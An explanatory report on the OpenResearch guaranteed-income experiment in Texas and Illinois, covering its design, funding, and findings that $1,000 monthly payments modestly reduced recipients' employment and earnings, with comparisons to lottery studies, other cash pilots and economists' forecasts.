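# Employment effects of guaranteed income: the OpenResearch experiment reported by Eva Vivalt and coauthors

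## The experiment and how it was set up

The OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study was a randomized experiment on guaranteed income, which is regular cash paid to a chosen group of people with no conditions on work or spending. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois (the recipients) got $1,000 a month, while 2,000 others (the control participants) got $50. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than control participants, not counting the payments. Recipients also worked one to two hours a week less, were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be employed, and did not end up in better jobs.

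A guaranteed income differs from a universal basic income, which would go to everyone. The experiment could show how individuals respond to the money, but not what happens when a whole town or country gets it, because the researchers spread the participants thinly over 19 counties.

### Why a payment with no strings

Most American cash benefits shrink as people earn more. If a benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar of wages, an hour of work at $15 leaves the worker only $7.50 better off. If that person then works less, it is hard to know whether the reason was the extra money from the benefit or the smaller gain from working. A flat payment removes the second reason. Someone who gets $1,000 a month regardless of earnings still gains the full $15, before tax, from another hour of work at that wage. Any change in work then reflects the income effect, which is how people change the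 amount they work when they have more money but the pay for an extra hour stays the same.

Standard theory implies that guaranteed income reduces work, because people want more time off as they get richer and outside cash makes a household less dependent on its wages. Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues start from this prediction in their publicly registered plan, *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, but add that real households may behave in more complicated ways.

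People can work less by not working at all (the extensive margin) or by working fewer hours while employed (the intensive margin). The distinction matters because both can reduce average hours by the same amount. Among 1,000 people, average weekly hours fall by two if everyone works two hours less or if 50 people quit 40-hour jobs, but only those who quit lose their connection to a workplace.

Supporters of unconditional cash also had reasons to hope for gains. The money could let people without savings hold out for a better job instead of taking the first one offered. It might pay for a car repair or childcare that makes a job possible, support a degree or a new business, or let someone look after a relative. If enough of this happened, working less for a while could be a good investment, which is why the researchers asked in detail about job quality, education and business plans as well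 as hours and pay.

### Who ran it and who paid

OpenResearch is a nonprofit that began in 2015 as YC Research and took its present name in 2020. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is on its board, according to OpenResearch's *About us*. He offered to fund a basic income experiment in 2016, according to OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024). *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* (Baggott, 2024) traces the project to his belief that AI may take enough jobs to make some form of basic income necessary.

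Published accounts of the experiment's funding differ. Baggott, writing for the University of Toronto, puts the cash payments at almost $40 million, including $24 million from OpenAI through OpenResearch. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food* reports a total of $45 million, including $14 million from Altman, $15 million from the Twitter founder Jack Dorsey and $6.5 million from the GitLab co-founder Sid Sijbrandij. The Hustle's *What happened in Sam Altman’s basic income study* reports that Altman put up $14 million and raised another $46 million. Paying 1,000 people $1,000 a month for 36 months comes to $36 million, and paying 2,000 people $50 a month adds $3.6 million, so Baggott's total is right for the monthly payments. The bigger figures probably include other costs. The split between Altman's own money and OpenAI's is less clear. Grants, including ones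 from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, helped pay for the research.

Two of the paper's six authors, Elizabeth Rhodes and Patrick Krause, work at OpenResearch, and the other four are at universities. The funder's known enthusiasm for guaranteed income is a reason to examine the design closely. Still, the employment result is not one an advocate would have hoped for, and OpenResearch disclosed it. Its *Unconditional Cash Study Executive Summary* (2024) reports that recipients worked less on average, though it calls the reduction "modest" and stresses that they "remained engaged in the workforce."

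The OpenResearch study paid each recipient $36,000, an unusually large amount for an American guaranteed income pilot. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. Together they paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, or about $12,000 per person.

### Finding 3,000 people

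Participants had to be between 21 and 40, with a 2019 household income of no more than 300% of the federal poverty level, which rises with household size. The organizers excluded anyone in subsidized housing and anyone whose household received federal disability payments (Supplemental Security Income or Social Security Disability Insurance). Extra cash could have made those people lose their benefits, and Rhodes and colleagues note that regaining them may take years. The results therefore do not cover people who live on disability benefits, although about a third of participants reported a disability.

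Two local nonprofits ran identical programs, one in ten counties of north central Texas, including the Dallas area, and one in nine counties of northern Illinois, including Chicago. They sent letters to 1,138,130 addresses, offering a chance to join a program that paid "$50 or more" a month. They made no public announcement, Rhodes explained in Ms. Magazine's *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?*. Rhodes and colleagues report that 38,823 people completed a short online questionnaire and 12,745 of them qualified. Of the eventual participants, 87% came through the mail, 12% through Fresh EBT, a phone app for checking food stamp balances, and about 1% through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

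The response rate was low, at around 3%, though many of the letters went to households that could not have qualified. Vivalt and colleagues compared the people they enrolled with census survey data on eligible people in the same counties, after adjusting for income group and type of county. The participants were more often renters (79% against 67%), more often women (67% against 62%) and slightly more likely to have a college degree (20% against 16%). They were similar on most other measures. People who reply to a letter offering money may still differ from others in ways that a census does not record.

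### Two lotteries

A first lottery decided which eligible applicants would enter the program. The researchers gave some applicants better odds than others so that at least 20% of the sample would come from each of three groups (non-Hispanic White, Black and Hispanic) and at least 30% from households below the poverty level.

Enrollment started in October 2019 with home visits. Interviewers had enrolled 1,317 people in person by mid-March 2020, when the pandemic stopped all fieldwork for about six weeks. They enrolled the remaining 1,683 by phone, finishing in October 2020. Throughout this period everyone received $50 a month and answered regular surveys. The researchers expected most dropouts to happen in the first few months, so they used the long wait to identify people who had stopped responding and spread them evenly across the two groups.

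The researchers then chose by lottery who would get $1,000 and who would get $50. They sorted participants into sets of three with similar race, income, state and other characteristics, and drew one person from each set to get the larger amount, so everyone had a 1 in 3 chance. They threw out any draw that left the groups noticeably different on important characteristics, and ran 1,000 simulated draws to confirm that this screening had not changed anyone's odds. They assigned the few participants who knew each other or shared an address to the same group, so that one friend wouldn't get $1,000 while another got $50.

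The groups that came out of this were nearly identical, as the baseline figures (from before the payments began) in Vivalt and colleagues show:

| At baseline | Recipients | Control participants |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| Hours worked per week, counting non-workers as zero | 21.7 | 22.1 |
| Household income per year | $29,950 | $29,895 |
| Own income per year | $21,255 | $21,172 |
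| Any children in the household | 56.8% | 57.1% |
| Living with a partner | 33.1% | 32.4% |
| Bachelor's degree | 20.2% | 20.5% |

The payments of $12,000 a year equaled about 40% of a typical recipient's household income. Reviewers at Pathways to Work, a US government guide to research on employment programs, rate the study's design "High," and random assignment with this degree of balance supports that rating. Random assignment also means that a "fall" in work is relative to what recipients would have done without the payments. Incomes rose in both groups over the three years as the economy recovered, but recipients earned less than they would have without the payments.

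### The $50, the benefits and the pandemic

Paying the control participants something helped keep them in the study. People who get nothing have little reason to answer surveys for three years, and if they drop out while recipients stay, the comparison becomes unreliable. The vague wording about "$50 or more" also helped with retention. Interviewers never mentioned that some people would get $1,000, so control participants were less likely to know they had missed out on it, and to resent that or quit. Rhodes and colleagues add an ethical reason, which is that they did not want the prospect of a large sum to pressure anyone into joining.

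Because the control group received $50 a month, the experiment measures the effect of an extra $950 a month, not $1,000. If the $50 and the frequent surveys changed people's behavior, comparing the two groups would not reveal the change, because both would share it. The team kept the records of thousands of eligible applicants who lost the first lottery, partly to check for this.

To keep the payments from reducing participants' other benefits in Illinois, some of the researchers and their partners worked with state representatives to pass a law, SB 1735. Under it, the payments did not count against food stamps, cash welfare, Medicaid, childcare assistance or energy assistance. Texas protected only Medicaid and energy assistance. For food stamps and cash welfare, it ignored the first $300 a quarter and counted the rest as income. It therefore ignored all of a control participant's $150 a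 quarter but counted $2,700 of a recipient's $3,000. Some Texas recipients may have lost food stamps for a time, which would make their gain over the control group smaller than $950 a month and the measured income effect slightly too small. The payments were gifts for tax purposes, so recipients owed no tax on them in either state.

The first year of payments ran from November 2020 into the autumn of 2021, when COVID was still disrupting work and childcare. Vaccines were widely available in the second and third years. All participants knew when the payments would end, and the organizers reminded them repeatedly during the final year.

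### What the researchers measured

Evidence on work came from four sources. The first was unemployment insurance (UI) records, which contain the quarterly earnings that employers report to state agencies. These records do not depend on anyone's memory, but they miss gig work and most self-employment, and the researchers could use them only for people who consented. The second was long interviews by the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center at baseline, about 18 months into the payments (the midline, April to August 2022) and at about 30 months (the endline, March to August 2023). The researchers held the endline a few months before the payments stopped to avoid capturing changes people made in preparation for losing them. The third was a short monthly web survey. The fourth was a phone app that asked participants to log 24 hours of activity on a random weekday and a random weekend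 day each month. Participants earned small fees for taking part in the research, but they received the monthly payments whether or not they took part.

Vivalt and colleagues registered the weight of each measurement in advance, so they could not pick whichever year gave the most interesting answer. In the interview data, the midline counts for 30% and the endline for 70%. In the web surveys, year one counts for 20%, year two for 30% and year three for 50%. Someone who worked 30 hours a week at midline and 20 at endline is therefore recorded as working 23 hours, rather than the plain average of 25. The researchers gave later measurements more weight to catch effects that build up slowly and to keep the pandemic year from dominating. If recipients cut back on work more as time went on, the headline figures will show a larger reduction than a plain average over the three years.

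The estimate itself comes from a simple regression:

Y = α + β × Treated + γX + ε

Y is the outcome, such as weekly hours. Treated is 1 for recipients and 0 for control participants, and X stands for baseline characteristics that help predict the outcome. The main estimate is β, the average effect of the larger payment. Because a lottery decided who got the larger payment, including X mainly makes the estimate of β more precise.

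The registered plan combined employment and weekly hours into one headline index, but the researchers later made employment alone the headline outcome. They also used survey answers for people who withheld consent to use their UI records, a substitution that was not explicit in the plan. Vivalt and colleagues disclose both decisions. The 3.9-point fall in employment combines the UI records with those survey answers.

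Even if the payments had changed nothing, about one comparison in twenty would look significant at the usual 5% level, and the job-quality questions alone supplied 35 main items. The paper therefore gives each result a q-value, a significance measure adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. If a reader accepts every result with a q-value below 0.05, about 5% of the accepted results should be false positives. The researchers also ranked their outcomes beforehand. The correction for a headline outcome such as employment counts only the other headline outcomes, while the correction for a subgroup comparison, or for anything the team thought of after filing the plan, counts every test in its family. Some fairly large differences are not significant after that stricter correction.

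## How recipients used the time, and why they worked less

Recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week than control participants. The best record of what they did instead comes from the phone diaries, which participants filled in by dragging activities into 15-minute slots on a calendar. If someone logged two activities at once, such as cooking and watching television, the researchers counted half the time toward each.

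The table lists the main differences Vivalt and colleagues found between the groups. Each true effect probably lies within about two standard errors (s.e.) of its estimate.

| Activity | Change in minutes per day (s.e.) | q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paid jobs | −9.1 (5.2) | 0.27 |
| Other ways of earning money | −2.6 (1.1) | 0.13 |
| Sleep | −7.3 (4.0) | 0.27 |
| Childcare | −4.0 (4.3) | 0.46 |
| Searching for a job | −0.5 (1.0) | 0.56 |
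| Self-improvement | +0.1 (2.3) | 0.64 |
| Housework and errands | +3.8 (3.4) | 0.37 |
| Travel other than commuting | +5.2 (1.6) | 0.02 |
| Solitary leisure | +5.2 (3.4) | 0.34 |
| Social leisure | +5.8 (3.9) | 0.34 |
| Other activities | +5.9 (2.6) | 0.13 |

The first two rows add up to nearly 12 minutes a day, or about 1.4 hours a week, in line with the overall drop of one to two hours. Social and solitary leisure together rose by 11 minutes a day, the largest gain, although neither increase is significant on its own. Only travel other than commuting passes the q-value test. Childcare and self-improvement did not detectably rise, and the estimates rule out increases of more than about five minutes a day in either. Participants with children at home did not spend more time on childcare either. The researchers also asked whom people were with and found no clear change, though time "with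 my boss" came closest, with a decrease.

The evidence that people worked less is much stronger than the evidence about where the time went. In surveys about typical weeks, recipients again reported working about 1.5 hours less, but no matching rise in free time. Time with friends and on entertainment barely differed between the groups, and recipients spent about 26 minutes a week less on recreation. The surveys had no single category for leisure, so people may have divided it up differently, but the finding that leisure rose most depends on the diaries.

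### Longer searches for similar jobs

Recipients may have worked less partly because the money let them wait for a better job. Their spells without a job were on average 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months. They were also more likely to look for work (6 percentage points above the control group's 60%) and to apply for a job (4 points above 49%). But they sent about 0.8 fewer applications in three months than the control group's 5.5, a difference that is not significant after correction for multiple tests.

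People who send fewer applications may be pickier, or they may be trying less hard. There is little evidence for the conclusion in OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on employment that recipients were "more selective." Recipients applied for jobs with about the same average pay as control participants did. They were willing to search for about as many months, and the lowest wage they would accept was no higher. Job seekers among the recipients were 6 points more likely to insist on interesting or meaningful work and 5 points more likely to insist on flexible hours, but neither difference is statistically significant after the correction. Some of the extra searching may reflect the approaching end of the payments, since recipients took more steps to find work in the final year.

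The extra 0.8 months is short compared with the usual effect of unemployment benefits. A typical participant who lost a job could draw about $200 a week in benefits, close to the weekly value of the extra $950 a month. A meta-analysis by Cohen and Ganong (2024), which Vivalt and colleagues use for comparison, implies that this much money would raise unemployment by much more. The effect was probably smaller because unemployment benefits stop when someone finds a job, while these payments continued.

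If searching longer had helped, recipients should have ended up in better jobs. The researchers tested this with 35 items in six components: whether people had enough work, benefits and training, informal work, hourly pay, job stability, and daily life at work (such as discrimination, boredom and fair treatment by a supervisor). On an index combining all six, recipients' job quality was 0.01 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation is the typical spread between people, so this is almost nothing, and the estimate rules out an improvement above 0.022 standard deviations. Recipients' hourly pay was 11 cents below the control average of $17.26, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 60 cents. Recipients reported slightly worse chances of promotion and slightly more shifts canceled at short notice, but both differences could easily be chance.

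This test is limited because only people with jobs can describe them. If the recipients who stopped working had been better paid, their absence would lower the average and could hide a real gain among those who kept working. But the pay difference would have to be extreme. In the combined UI and survey data, employment was 3.9 percentage points below the control group's 63%, so about one worker in 16 is missing. For their absence to lower average pay by 60 cents an hour, those workers would have to earn nearly $10 an hour more than the ones who stayed.

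Recipients were as likely as control participants to miss work because of illness, transport problems or a lack of childcare, so the money did not appear to remove these obstacles.

### Study, business and health

The researchers found little evidence that recipients worked less because they went back to school. In records from the National Student Clearinghouse, which covers 97% of American colleges and similar institutions, about 15% of control participants enrolled in a program after high school. Recipients were 1 percentage point more likely to enroll, which is not a significant difference. Recipients in their twenties seem to have studied a little more and those in their thirties a little less, but neither difference is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The estimate for the younger group is about 35 extra minutes of school a week. Even if that estimate is right,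 the extra schooling would replace only about a quarter of the 2.1 hours a week by which their work fell.

Recipients became more interested in business. They were 3 percentage points more likely to have an idea for one than control participants, 58% of whom had one. They were also slightly more willing to take risks, both by their own account and in a gamble for real money. These differences are significant after correction. Recipients were not significantly more likely to have started a business or helped start one, although the estimate does not rule out an increase of up to 2.6 points. The effect seemed to grow over time and came close to significance in year three. The new ventures included printing T-shirts and running a vending machine in an apartment block. Income from self-employment did not rise, so these ventures could not have replaced much of the lost income.

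The share of recipients who reported a disability was 4.3 percentage points higher than the control group's 31%, and the share whose condition limited their work was also 4.3 points higher than the control group's 28%. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that recipients may have seen doctors more and received more diagnoses, or that people out of work may come to think of themselves as disabled, partly to ease the stigma of not having a job. By the endline interviews, none of the disability differences was significant. Poor health therefore probably doesn't explain most of the drop in work, which grew over the first two and a half years while the difference in disability faded.

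In the first year, recipients reported higher life satisfaction than control participants, more satisfaction with things like their health and standard of living, and a better balance of good and bad feelings. By year two, these gains had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant, and by the end recipients scored slightly, but not significantly, below control participants. Recipients may have grown used to the money.

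### Which recipients cut back most

The averages could hide large differences between people. The researchers compared many subgroups but treated all of these comparisons as exploratory, and few remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The survey estimates for work are as follows.

| Group at baseline | Hours per week (s.e.) | Employment, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
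| Under 30 | −2.1 (0.9) | −4 |
| 30 or over | −1.1 (0.9) | +1 |
| No bachelor's degree | −2.1 (0.8) | −4 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.2 (1.1) | +2 |
| Men | −1.3 (1.1) | 0 |
| Women and others | −1.4 (0.8) | −3 |
| Illinois | −1.4 (0.8) | −1 |
| Texas | −1.7 (0.9) | −4 |

Younger recipients and those without degrees appear to account for most of the drop in work. These groups overlap, and the gaps in hours between younger and older recipients and between those with and without degrees could each be due to chance alone, even though the gap by degree is large.

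Income before the program may matter too. Household income, not counting the payments, fell by $4,500 a year among people above the poverty line and by $2,900 among those below it. OpenResearch found a similar pattern in the combined hours of recipients and their partners, which fell by 3.7 a week in the highest income group and 2.1 in the lowest. This makes sense because poorer households have more urgent uses for an extra dollar. But when people gave a single figure for their own income, the fall was larger below the poverty line ($3,400) than above it ($2,100).

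The gap between the states is wider in earnings than in hours. When the researchers combined payroll records with surveys, they found that wages fell by about $2,900 a year in Texas and $200 in Illinois. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it may be noise. They offer four possible reasons. Living costs are lower in Texas, so the payments buy more. Texas also has fewer public benefits, so the payments may have changed recipients' lives more. Its job market grew faster, which could make quitting feel safer. Finally, its minimum wage is lower, so some available jobs pay very little, and recipients could afford to refuse them. The researchers doubt this last reason, because recipients did not demand higher wages than control participants.

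The effect on work may also depend on how readily people joined the study. The researchers randomly varied how many letters each address received. Recipients worked 1.7 hours a week less among people who got one or two letters, but 1.3 hours more among those who got three or more, though the second estimate is very imprecise. If people who need more persuading to join respond less to the money, the effect on the wider population would be smaller than the study's main estimates.

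The results for parents seem to conflict. OpenResearch reports that single parents worked 2.8 fewer hours a week, compared with about 41 minutes less for everyone else. But Vivalt and colleagues found that household income fell more for people without children, by $6,300 a year compared with $3,000 for people with children. People without children also cut their paid work more, according to the diaries.

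The two comparisons divide people differently. OpenResearch's "everyone else" includes both childless people and parents with partners, while the paper's group with children includes both single parents and parents with partners. Both results can be true if parents with partners hardly cut their own hours. Household income also includes a partner's earnings, which single parents usually don't have. Chance may explain the rest of the difference. When the researchers added up each person's income source by source, the losses were much closer, at $2,300 for people without children and $1,600 for people with them. Neither loss is significant after correction, and neither is the single-parent result, so it would be premature to conclude that either group responds more.

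### Lost output or greater choice

The paper and OpenResearch's own summary draw different lessons from the same experiment. Vivalt and colleagues conclude that other productive activities do not appear to offset the lost work. Their best argument is that they looked where an offset was most likely and could often rule out even small gains. Recipients' partners also cut their hours by about as much as recipients did, so the loss extends beyond the recipients themselves. A degree or a business might still pay off after the study, but few recipients had started either because of the payments.

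Recipients who worked an hour less gave up the full wage for that hour, so Vivalt and her coauthors infer that they value time off highly. The well-being results cast some doubt on this inference, since recipients with more free time were no happier after the first year. An economist who trusts people's choices more than their reported feelings will give those results less weight.

OpenResearch emphasizes that the payments gave recipients more choice about how much to work. In the third year, recipients had an average individual income of about $48,300 including the payments, compared with $38,800 for control participants, so they could work less and still have a higher income. The recipients it interviewed used this freedom in different ways. Nathan halved his 50-hour week to spend time with his four-year-old son. Tessa, who had a brain injury and could not get disability benefits, left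 a warehouse job that was damaging her health. Shawn had been working 72 hours a week and wanted a break. Lisa took a pay cut to enter a new field and was earning close to $100,000 a year two years later.

Averages are bad at detecting this kind of variety. An employment effect of 3.9 points means about 39 fewer people in work per 1,000 recipients. If those 39 were split evenly among six reasons, each reason would account for six or seven people, or less than 1 point. The researchers asked people why they were not working, but the standard error on each answer was about 1 point, too large to detect such a small change. The estimates for school, illness, childcare problems and care of elderly relatives were each about 1 point higher among recipients, while "preferring to stay at home" did not change. This pattern is consistent with people leaving work for many different reasons, but also with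 noise.

The interviews can't show whether the payments caused these changes, because control participants also change careers and cut their hours to be with their children. If the payments had produced many people like Lisa, average pay should have risen, and if they had produced many like Nathan, time spent on childcare should have risen, but neither did. OpenResearch is right that the money gave people more options, but that would be true however they spent the time. The averages give little support to its more specific suggestions, such as choosier job searches and more time with children.

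OpenResearch found evidence against the fear that free money makes people care less about work. Its *Key Findings* on attitudes to work reports that recipients scored 2% higher than control participants on an index of how much they value work, based on questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Recipients were also more likely to support work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Some who found jobs during the program told interviewers that they had succeeded through their own effort and that others would waste the money. One recipient, Kenzie, who used some of the money to train for an insurance license, said that her ex-husband "wouldn't have done anything good with this opportunity."

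The 2% rise makes it unlikely that recipients worked less because they had stopped valuing work, though the rise is small and people who receive free money may feel some pressure to say that work matters. The interviews mostly help explain the views of people who moved into jobs, so they provide less evidence about why others cut back on work.

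## How the result compares with lottery studies, other cash experiments and economists' forecasts

For each extra dollar they received, recipients earned about 16 cents less and their households about 29 cents less. Economists call this ratio the marginal propensity to earn (MPE), which is −0.16 for individuals. To judge how large that response is, they often compare it with that of lottery winners, who also get money without any change in what an extra hour of work pays.

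### Lottery winners

A lottery prize often arrives all at once, but the winner may work less for many years afterward. Researchers therefore have to decide how much of the prize to count as income in each year. Most rely on the permanent income hypothesis, under which people spread a windfall over the rest of their lives. Suppose the interest rate equals the discount rate d, which is how much less people value spending a year from now than spending today. Someone with n years left then uses this share of the money each year:

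Share per year = [d / (1 + d)] ÷ [1 − (1 + d)^(−n)]

If d is 2.5% and a person has 51 years left, roughly the case for a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80, the share is 3.4%. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that a typical recipient following this rule would use only about 10% of the money in three years, or about $95 of the extra $950 a month, and save the rest.

Recipients reported spending $306 a month more than control participants (s.e. $48), who spent $4,139. Of the increase, $133 went on everyday goods and services such as food and utilities, $52 on durable goods and cars, $50 on education, health and children, $34 on housing, and $37 on gifts, loans and other expenses. Giving up wages for time off is also a way of using the money. The table shows where each extra dollar went, with small discrepancies from rounding.

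| Use of each extra dollar | As reported | Adjusted for unreported spending |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spending | 32 cents | 54 cents |
| Household earnings given up | 29 cents | 29 cents |
| Change in net worth | −2 cents | −2 cents |
| Unaccounted for | 41 cents | 21 cents |

The adjustment is needed because people forget or leave out purchases. The US government's main consumer survey captures only about 73% of the spending in comparable national figures. Hidden savings probably don't explain the missing money, since recipients ended up with an estimated $1,000 more net debt than control participants. Even at the top of the confidence interval, a gain of about $5,000, recipients would have used 85% of the money. The lifetime model cannot produce a share above 50% at any discount rate.

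The assumption about saving matters because it sets the denominator of the MPE. Someone who wins $100,000 and then earns $1,500 a year less has an MPE of −0.44 if she uses $3,400 of the prize each year. If she uses all of it in the first year, her MPE for that year is about −0.02.

Vivalt and colleagues calculated MPEs both ways for two lottery studies, one of American winners by Golosov and colleagues (2023) and one of Swedish winners by Cesarini and colleagues (2017). They did the same for their own experiment and for Baby's First Years, which gave monthly payments to low-income mothers.

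| Study | MPE if people spread the money over a lifetime | MPE if people save none of it |
|---|---|---|
| American lottery winners | −0.43 | −0.02 |
| Swedish lottery winners | −0.27 | −0.01 |
| OpenResearch recipients | −2.63 | −0.27 |
| Baby's First Years mothers | −1.92 | −0.25 |

The table gives the OpenResearch figure as −0.27 rather than −0.16, apparently because it divides the payments among all the adults in a household (about 1.7 on average).

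In either column, the OpenResearch effect is at least six times as large as the effect on American lottery winners. But the lifetime column makes little sense for monthly payments, because an MPE of −2.63 would mean that recipients gave up $2.63 in wages for every dollar they allowed themselves to use. The four results are similar only if lottery winners save most of their prizes while people on monthly payments spend the money as it comes. Vivalt and colleagues favor this mixed comparison and call the effect moderate on that basis. They describe it as arguably larger than the Swedish effect, although the two are equal in their table. If recipients saved $5,000, their MPE would be about −0.32, still smaller than the American winners' −0.43.

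The spending data are better for the OpenResearch recipients than for lottery winners, because the researchers asked recipients what they spent, whereas lottery studies have mostly had to infer spending from a model. If winners actually spend their prizes faster than the model assumes, their true marginal propensities to earn (MPEs) are closer to zero than estimated, and the OpenResearch effect is large by comparison. There are reasons to expect winners to save more, though. They tend to be older and richer than the recipients were, and people may be more inclined to save a lump sum than a monthly payment.

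### Other experiments with cash

Between 1968 and 1980, the US government ran four randomized experiments, with about 8,700 participants in total, on a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as a family earns more. Participants had two reasons to work less: they had extra income, and they lost some of it when they earned more. The shrinking payment also gave them a reason to hide their earnings. Later researchers found that participants had systematically misreported their income, and also found mistakes in the random assignment, people who never took part, and different dropout rates between groups. For these reasons, the trials are a poor comparison for a flat payment in the 2020s.

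Recent cash experiments are closer in design to the OpenResearch study. The table combines details from Vivalt and colleagues with employment estimates from *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a February 2026 review by Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew.

| Experiment | Recipients | Monthly payment | Duration | Employment, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby's First Years, four US cities | 400 | $333 | About 6 years | −1 |
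| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | 1,067 | $300 to $400 | 9 months | +0.2 |
| Compton Pledge, California | 695 | About $450 | 2 years | −5 |
| BIG:LEAP, Los Angeles | 3,202 | $1,000 | 12 months | −4 |
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | 1,000 | $1,000 | 3 years | −4.1 |

(The review's figure for OpenResearch differs slightly from the current estimate of −3.9.)

Baby's First Years and Chelsea Eats found no significant effect on employment. The Baby's First Years result is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds, because the estimates ranged from −5.6 to +2.9 points depending on how the data were pooled. The Compton study found a moderate fall in earned income.

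Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, collected the 30 American pilots since 2017 that assigned payments at random and published employment results. On average, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points, but the results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 points in Denver. In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients (Chelsea, Compton, BIG:LEAP and OpenResearch), employment fell by an average of 3.2 points. Without OpenResearch, it still fell by an average of 2.9 points.

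The Economic Security Project, which advocates for guaranteed income and has helped fund pilots, reads the evidence differently. Its 2026 memo, *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients*, covers more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment." It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programs with relevant findings.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the two reviews count as evidence. The Economic Security Project mixes randomized trials with before-and-after figures and participants' own accounts. In Seattle, for instance, it reports that employment rose from 37% to 66% during the pilot, but employment was rising for many people as the pandemic receded. In the OpenResearch experiment, the share of control participants with a job rose from 59% at baseline to an average of 74% in later surveys. In a before-and-after comparison,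 the $50 a month they received would appear to have caused that 15-point gain.

The memo also emphasizes full-time work, reporting a 10-point rise in full-time employment among participants in Ithaca, New York. Corinth and Mayhew list an effect of zero there on having any job. Both figures could be right if people moved from part-time to full-time work. The memo cites the OpenResearch experiment's finding that single parents worked fewer second jobs, but leaves out the overall fall in employment.

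This doesn't explain why Corinth and Mayhew's average is positive when their largest pilots point to a negative effect. Small samples are part of the reason. Half of the 30 pilots had 151 recipients or fewer. By a rough calculation, a pilot with 151 recipients and a typical control group has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on employment, even if nobody drops out, so it could easily miss a 4-point fall or show a large rise by chance.

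Small samples should push results both up and down, however, and the smallest pilots don't raise the average. In Corinth and Mayhew's data, the 20 pilots with up to 200 recipients average −0.5 points. The six with 272 to 402 recipients average +7.6, mostly because of large gains in Denver, Rochester and Oakland. The other 24 pilots average −0.9. Weighting each pilot by its number of recipients also makes the overall average slightly negative, at about −0.4.

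Attrition could also bias the results in either direction if people who lost their jobs were more likely to stop answering surveys in one group than in the other. The average pilot lost 37% of its participants, among the pilots for which Corinth and Mayhew could determine attrition. But differences in attrition don't clearly explain why some pilots found positive effects and others found negative ones. BIG:LEAP lost 55% of its sample and OpenResearch lost very little, yet both found a drop of about 4 percentage points.

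Payment size explains even less. Five pilots paid $1,000 a month, and their results ranged from −7 points in Alameda to +20 in Denver. Corinth and Mayhew also found no sign that employment fell more where payments were larger relative to household income. Among the four largest pilots, Chelsea paid the least in total and was the only one where employment did not fall, which hints at a pattern, but four pilots are too few to establish it.

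Corinth and Mayhew also compared the pilots with older research by calculating elasticities, the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in income. The OpenResearch elasticity is −0.18, so a 10% rise in income lowers employment by 1.8%. This effect is on the high side of earlier consensus estimates but not extreme. A 2012 review for the Congressional Budget Office put the normal range between −0.1 and 0, and the National Academies suggested in 2019 a range from 0 for men to −0.12 for married women. Studies of Alaska's annual payment to residents range from about zero to −0.18. Lippold and Łuczywek (2023) compared parents of children just under and just over six, who received different child tax credits, and estimated an elasticity of −0.5 for low-income parents of young children.

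Programs that pay people only if they work have instead raised employment. Paycheck Plus offered a tax credit to low-income workers, mainly those without dependent children, in New York and Atlanta. A synthesis of the two trials found that it raised employment by a little under 2 percentage points in the second and third years, though earnings did not change significantly.

### What economists expected

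Before the results were known, Vivalt and colleagues asked experts to predict them. They emailed 795 researchers affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of leading American economists, of whom 136 completed the survey and 43 answered its employment questions. The NBER researchers were not paid. About 94 users of the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website for forecasting study results, also made predictions and could earn rewards for accuracy.

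The table gives the average forecasts of effects at the end of the program. The column for all forecasters leaves out a few extreme answers.

| Outcome | All forecasters | NBER affiliates | NBER labor economists | Platform users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| Employment, percentage points | −0.2 | −1.2 | −2.1 | +0.3 | −2.9 |
| Yearly wages in UI records | +$900 | −$300 | Not reported | +$1,100 | −$2,700 |
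| Hourly wage | +$0.90 | +$1.20 | +$0.90 | +$0.70 | −$0.20 |
| Length of time without a job, weeks | +3.0 | +3.9 | +3.5 | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| Looking for work, percentage points | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.9 | Not asked | +7.0 |
| Enrolled in further education, percentage points | +4.0 | +3.1 | +2.6 | +4.4 | +0.2 |

The employment result here is −2.9 rather than −3.9 because the forecasters were predicting survey answers from the end of the study.

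Vivalt and colleagues conclude that the NBER affiliates predicted the effects on work fairly accurately, since their forecasts were generally within the confidence intervals. This is a lenient test because the survey estimate for employment over the whole study is −2.2 percentage points with a standard error of 1.2, so even a forecast of no effect would have been inside the interval. The average NBER affiliate expected less than half of the actual fall in employment and about a third of the fall in hours. For wages in UI records, the average forecast was about a ninth of the actual loss, though the median forecast of −$700 was somewhat closer.

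The labor economists did better, predicting about three quarters of the drop in both employment and hours. Their forecast for time without a job was exactly right. But there were only 16 or 17 of them, and their individual forecasts varied so widely that any one economist was likely to be far off.

Forecasters were less accurate about wages, education and job searching. They expected the money to raise hourly wages and lead to more education, but it did neither. They also expected recipients to search less for jobs, but recipients searched more. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have overlooked how the approaching end of the payments would affect recipients.

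### Limits on generalizing

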